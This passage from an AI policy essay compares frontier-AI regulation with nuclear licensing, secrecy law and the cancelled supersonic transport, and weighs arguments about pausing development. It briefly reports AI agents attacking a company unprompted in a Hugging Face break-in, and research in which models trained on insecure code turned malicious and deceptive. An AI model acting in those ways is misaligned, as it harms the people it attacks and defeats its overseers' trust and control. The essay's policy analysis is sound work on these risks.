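Congress could supplement permits with a version of the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the nuclear industry would owe after an accident. Under an AI version of the present scheme, each developer would buy private insurance, and all of them would pay into a fund after a disaster that exceeded one company's coverage. A $20 billion fund would require $200 million from each of 100 reactor owners, but $4 billion from each of five AI developers. The developers would have a strong reason to watch one another, and victims would be less likely to depend on a bankrupt company for compensation.

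The liability cap is harder to justify. Unlike the reactor builders of 1957, AI companies have been building for years without one, so the public would give up claims for little in return.

Amodei opposes any weakening of liability. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed safety laws. He also thinks liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. A company can lose no more than it owns, so lawsuits give it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than that.

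### The case for a single federal regulator

In The National Interest, Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, who study Chinese strategy, call for a system for AI as clear and centralised as the one the 1954 Act created for nuclear energy. They start from President Eisenhower's warning to the United Nations in December 1953 that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too. Congress responded the next year by opening nuclear energy to private companies under one federal regulator, the AEC. They credit this framework with helping the United States to commercialise the technology and lead in it safely for generations.

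Their account leaves out that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) lost public trust by promoting the industry it regulated, and that Congress abolished it. States also kept some influence under central regulation, as New York showed in the dispute over the Shoreham nuclear plant. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act supports giving one agency the expertise to judge reactors or AI models, but it is a poor argument for also making that agency responsible for winning a race to develop the technology.

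Congress is debating how far federal AI rules should displace state ones. A House draft from June by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that leading developers would face audits twice a year in return. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A single set of rules would be simpler for developers, but preemption would stop states from fixing gaps such as California's narrow definition of an incident.

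### Would licensing need a new law?

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a study for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether existing powers could support a full licensing system for AI hardware, training and release. Their short answer was "no", but they found partial substitutes. Export controls already restrict some hardware and software, and the Federal Trade Commission has settled cases over illegally collected data by making companies delete the models they built with it.

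Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress must act. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes.

Even with a new statute, the agency could be slow. White House officials can take 90 days to review a major proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. Together these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time spent writing the rule. An agency also needs separate approval to put the same questions to ten or more companies. Mark and Scher say this approval can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 if the last 60-day review is included.

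They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these procedures. Some exemptions seem necessary if models change every few months. But public procedures also catch mistakes. The long hearings on emergency cooling exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts.

Companies could challenge a licence as a restriction on speech. In 1990s litigation over Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, courts distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training but not a model's weights. If a court treated releasing a model as speech, the licensing agency would need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review. It would also have to justify each refusal, which is hard to combine with a rule that developers must prove their models safe. The agency's rules would be more likely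 to survive a challenge if they regulated what a model can do regardless of the opinions it expresses, because courts apply a less demanding test to such rules.

### Private ownership and copyable weights

Private ownership makes licensing politically harder for AI than it was for reactors. An AI licence would restrict work that companies already do freely, whereas the nuclear licence of 1954 allowed them into a field that had been closed to them. Mark and Scher put private investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024, and they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and from what point. But private ownership alone does not rule out licensing, since steamboat owners were also in business long before Congress required licences.

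Copying is the more serious objection. The AEC could recall uranium from a laboratory or close a reactor. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying it takes:

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours

Withdrawing a developer's licence does not remove copies of weights it has already published, so regulators would have only one chance to make the right decision. An American licence also would not bind foreign developers such as DeepSeek. Licensing suits models that stay on a developer's own computers, but only if they cannot be stolen. Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one of the main reasons for its six-week delay.

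### Could the government classify AI research?

A licence for models would not stop researchers from publishing the methods behind them. Mark and Scher therefore consider a second system, modelled on Restricted Data, in which federal agencies could classify sensitive AI research, including work by private scientists. Anyone who published it would face penalties like those for publishing other classified information. No agency has this power now, so Congress would again have to pass a law.

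Such a law would face much stronger constitutional objections than licensing. The First Amendment protects academic research, and probably commercial research to a lesser degree. An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to do so in the Pentagon Papers case, and no appeal court ruled on the injunction it won in the *Progressive* case.

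Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that they saw no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to the evidence about the bomb. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that AI agents can attack a company without being told to, but it did not cause irreparable damage. A judge would also want to know how publishing a particular paper would lead to a disaster.

Classification would also be difficult to enforce. Marking a paper secret does not stop anyone from printing it, so the government would have to seek an injunction or prosecute. A trial can confirm secrets or reveal more of them, which is one reason officials often deal with leaks privately. Mark and Scher also cite Jack Teixeira, who pleaded guilty after secret military documents appeared in Discord chat rooms in 2023. AI research would be even harder to contain because people can share it and begin to use it on personal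 computers.

Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped keep the bomb from terrorists, but they acknowledge that the basic physics was public and that the materials were hard to obtain. The scarcity of those materials more likely explains why terrorists have not acquired the bomb, and it has no close equivalent in AI.

### Can a model produce Restricted Data?

In the Princeton University blog post *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that existing secrecy law may cover some AI output. If a chatbot explains how to build a nuclear weapon, its answer could be Restricted Data even if every fact in it came from a public source. The government made that argument about the *Progressive* article. It had also classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976.

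If a model stays on the developer's computers behind effective filters, perhaps only its answers would be secret. But if a developer published weights from which people could retrieve the same information, Zhang and Henderson think the weights themselves might be "born secret". They add that the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state laws on the subject, so it might override the parts of a state AI law that deal with nuclear information.

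In theory, the Department of Energy could use the Act to license AI models by declaring that those failing certain safety criteria are probably capable of producing Restricted Data, and then requiring permits for them. Bullock and colleagues consider this "somewhat unlikely" without new legislation. Courts might strike it down as a prior restraint, and the government would have trouble showing in advance that a developer had "reason to believe" its model would be used to harm the United States or help another country.

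Zhang and Henderson think that last point would be easier to establish. Anthropic, for example, has publicly warned about nuclear and other weapons risks from AI. Zhang and Henderson also read the *Progressive* ruling as inferring the publisher's knowledge from the danger of the article. But the judge in that case was assessing a specific article, and a general warning about future models does not show what any one model will reveal. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must also personally classify privately produced data, which would be impractical for millions of chatbot answers.

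The Act's narrow subject limits it even more. The Act might justify blocking the release of weights that contain a usable nuclear bomb design, but Restricted Data does not include information about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### What secrecy would cost safety research

Researchers who try to make AI safe need many of the same findings as people who want to make it more powerful or more dangerous. Mark and Scher mention a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. The models sometimes became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Developers can learn about a hidden danger in training from this result, but a saboteur could also use it. If the government had classified it, most outside researchers could not have checked it or looked for the cause.

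Szilard blamed secrecy for delaying the atomic bomb. The same kind of secrecy could do even more harm in AI safety, because several rival companies are building similar systems, and a company that discovers a dangerous flaw needs to be able to warn the others.

Secrecy already makes it difficult to test AI models for nuclear knowledge. A tester has to know the correct answer to judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon are right, and that answer may be secret. Zhang and Henderson point out that a few large companies might settle such questions privately with the government, but that smaller developers need a clear procedure. They doubt whether restricting information is the right approach, and suggest concentrating on what people could do with it. For nuclear weapons, that mostly means guarding uranium and plutonium, which is the point Phillips wanted to make with his bomb design.

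Broad secrecy would also weaken licensing. Independent auditors and evaluators are useful largely because they can tell outsiders what they find, and the AEC lost trust when it tried to hide the results of its cooling tests. A narrower rule could require companies to guard the weights of dangerous models while leaving researchers free to publish how models fail. This rule would be easier to defend in court if Mark and Scher are right that weights are not protected speech. Some safety research needs direct access to weights, but a regulator could give vetted outsiders that access without making their conclusions secret.

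## Could a legislature stop advanced AI as it stopped the supersonic transport?

A licensing law lets development continue under certain conditions. Congress went further in 1971, when it ended federal support for the supersonic transport against the President's wishes. Several writers on AI think such decisions are more common than people suppose, and have collected cases in which governments, companies or scientists delayed or gave up a technology.

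### The record of abandoned technologies

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who then studied AI governance at Cambridge, disputes the common assumption that the military and economic rewards of advanced AI are too great for anyone to restrain it. He argues that people once thought the same about technologies that never arrived. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.

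In an online comment, Maas described a list of about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, many of which still needed much more analysis. He had subjectively rated each for how strong the restraint was and how well it might transfer to AI. Because he was looking for restraint, the list can show that restraint happens but not how often. He suspects the list is too short, since abandoned projects leave few records. That is plausible, but a longer list would still not count the technologies that people could have stopped but didn't.

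Some of Maas's cases involve no decision to hold back. Weavers did without the flying shuttle until 1733 because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas defends using such a wide range of cases, arguing that there is no principled way to count some societies' technological choices as evidence and exclude others'. He is probably right that technology could have developed in more ways than it did. But the fact that a premodern society never adopted a tool is weak evidence about whether Congress can stop companies that are already selling one.

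AI Impacts uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which produced the study of American nuclear power. The project counts only cases in which someone gave up a likely gain because of harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related writing, then examine the promising ones using a standard set of questions. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated and many more they have not.

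| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to limit global warming | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even the experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, protest movements and accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards that take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

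The SST is not on the list. It would be a doubtful entry, because the plane would probably have lost money.

### Did anyone give up something valuable?

The main objection to all these lists is that many of the technologies were unprofitable or did not work, so there was little temptation to resist. Maas accepts that this explains some of his cases. Korzekwa raises a related doubt about the AI Impacts cases in a post now titled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Society would have gained enormously from earlier COVID-19 vaccines, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from them. He thinks this uncertainty about who stood to gain is the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance.

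Maas replies that hindsight distorts the record. Once a state has dropped a project, people tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to finish it if it had been workable. He finds that political infighting or instability ended some projects, and that states dropped a few out of real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, adds examples of medical technologies whose value is hard to deny. She writes that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

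Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, objects that people can easily restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. It says the real test is a technology with unique capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built. Drago quotes this objection in *Technocalvinism* and replies that it can never be proved wrong, because Mechanize can always say that an abandoned technology must not have offered a decisive advantage.

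That is a good answer to the claim that the future is already fixed, but it doesn't address the point about substitutes. The Boeing 747 was an excellent substitute for the SST, slower but much cheaper to fly. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence against Mechanize's view, though some of those countries could rely on an ally's weapons.

### The SST and AI compared

Congress stopped the SST by refusing to pay for it. The same refusal would barely affect frontier AI, because private companies pay for most of it. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) gives capital spending plans for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta:

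220 + 205 + 170 + 145 = $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day

The government had spent $864 million on the SST, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. The four companies together spend that much in less than four days. Boeing would have needed $3 billion to $4 billion for production, perhaps $25 billion to $32 billion today, which is about two weeks of the four companies' spending. Some of that spending goes to warehouses and ordinary computing, but the conclusion would hold even if only half went to AI.

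The Dickey-Wicker amendment of 1996 is a closer precedent for refusing public money to a field with private backers. As Sandberg describes in *Differential Technology Development*, Congress barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. The field continued with private funding and with money from some states, which wanted to keep researchers from moving abroad.

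Private investors can lose interest too. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. If investors lost confidence, AI could slow sharply without any legislature deciding that it should.

The SST's opponents also had an advantage in procedure. After the House struck out the money, supporters needed majorities in both chambers to restore it, and Nixon could not bring it back with a veto. A law against training certain AI models would have to pass both chambers and then get the President's signature or survive a veto, which takes two-thirds of those voting. The majorities of March 1971 would have fallen well short:

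- In the House, 216 of 419 members voted to stop the SST, and an override would have needed 280.
- In the Senate, 51 of 97 did, and an override would have needed 65.

An aircraft is also easier to monitor than software. Boeing was building two large prototypes, and anyone under the flight path of a finished SST would have heard it. A company can copy a trained model in hours and run it in any suitable data centre. Training is easier to notice because it needs so many chips, but Korzekwa points out that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine.

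Demand for the SST and for advanced AI differs just as much. Airlines had ordered few SSTs and would have had nothing to fly until Boeing finished the aircraft. Maas thinks past restraint was easier when a project faced long, uncertain development and had no profitable uses along the way. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next, so they have customers and revenue to defend.

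Congress stopped the SST even though it had foreign competitors, as advanced AI does. The Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom had wanted to halt supersonic airliners abroad as well, according to Arena Magazine's *The dream of speed*, but Concorde still flew. Because Concorde failed commercially, the United States lost little by dropping out. Congress could not count on losing as little by stopping AI. If a rival government gained a large lead in AI that can find software flaws or design weapons, the damage would be far greater than one aircraft manufacturer's lost sales.

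### Where public decisions do bind AI

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, and when many parties are involved. The supersonic transport met all three conditions for a successful ban. AI meets only the first, so the most promising controls are on what developers need to train and run large models.

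Data centres need land and local permission. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centre construction, according to the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

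Few of these voters seem to have been trying to stop advanced AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reported concerns about energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) found anger over utility costs and pollution. The SST's opponents had similarly mixed motives. But Congress's vote ended the only American SST project, while a company that loses in one town can build its data center in another.

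State governments can do more. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of almost $3.3 billion, and Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the exemption (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The exemption is the closest equivalent in AI to the SST appropriation, but it is worth less than half a percent of what the four companies plan to spend in a year. A moratorium would matter more, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for one during the campaign, to last until the legislature could pass restrictions. States also regulate utilities and can make large new users wait for electricity or pay more for it, though some companies would respond by generating their own.

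Chips offer the tightest control because so few companies can make the best ones. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that several stages of the supply chain depend on one or a few companies worldwide, so a handful of governments could restrict the supply. Congress used a similar indirect control in 2006, when it barred banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Sandberg credits the ban with preventing the growth of a market aimed at Americans, although some people got round it. Export controls on encryption software in the 1990s largely failed because code was so easy to move. Chips, as physical goods, should be easier to control, but a rule on new chips would not affect those already installed.

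The federal government has also shown that existing law can stop a release. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the administration was restricting releases with few rules and little transparency. The orders limited customers' access, but the companies could still develop and test models internally.

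### Who is asking for a slowdown?

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They worried that AI could soon speed up its own development until no one could understand or control the results. They wanted the option "to buy time" (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

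Their reason for going to the government was competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed. A voluntary halt is fragile for the same reason. If each of five developers had a 90 percent chance of keeping to one, and they decided independently, the chance that all five would is:

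0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent

If one company broke the agreement, the others would probably be tempted to follow. Even so, in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together voluntarily. They judged coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. State legislators may have had little choice but to rely on voluntary action, since no state can bind developers worldwide.

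On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings are awkward for the defendants, but a judge may well hesitate to stop an industry under a general consumer statute when neither Congress nor the state legislature has voted to do so. Even if the court ordered a halt, developers outside the case could continue.

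Only governments can deal with foreign competitors, and the United States and China have begun to talk. After a September summit, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI under human control. Neither government has announced a limit on training. Until they have a limit that each can verify, neither country's legislature could slow its own companies without worrying about the other country's companies.

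### The case for slowing down and the case against

People who want to slow AI argue that safety research and oversight are falling behind, and that nobody can undo the worst outcomes. The Hugging Face break-in strengthens the first point. Grace adds that slowing AI need not require a world government or a permanent ban. A law, a shift in funding or a shared rule among researchers could each slow it for a while. She thinks people are wrong to dismiss a delay as worthless because it is temporary.

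Opponents reply that the most careful developers would slow down first and leave the lead to reckless ones. Grace lists several other objections, including that safety work may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, and that a pause now could make later progress faster. The last objection is a serious problem for a pause that covers only training, so a pause would have to cover chips as well. If companies stopped training but kept buying chips, and their computing power doubled every year, they would have four times as much when they resumed two years later.

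A long ban would also forgo whatever AI could do against other dangers. In remarks quoted in *Muddling Along*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but the chance of death or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50 percent. Taking 50 percent and spreading the risk evenly, each year without AI costs:

1 − 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.7 percent

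On those numbers a permanent ban would be a mistake, but a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.7 percentage points, from 20 percent to below 19.3. This calculation assumes that advanced AI would remove the other dangers at once, which favours going ahead, but it leaves out the diseases that AI might cure during the pause. Alexander thinks that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot. AI Impacts considers his 50 percent estimate far too high and cites Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from biological threats this century. If that were the only other danger, a year's delay would add about 0.03 percentage points of risk, and even a long pause could be worthwhile.

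Enforcement is the other main disagreement about a long ban. Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose, two critics of an indefinite pause, fear that it would require a global police state, because research could move abroad and better algorithms might eventually let people build dangerous AI on a personal computer. AI Impacts answers that innovation depends on skilled people, capital and institutions that do not easily move, and that algorithms would improve more slowly once money and talent had gone elsewhere. It admits that most of its historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. Korzekwa raises the harder problem that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, so a ban that worked as well as past restraint on nuclear power could still fail. Two nuclear plants are only about twice as dangerous as one, so preventing most of them removes most of the risk.
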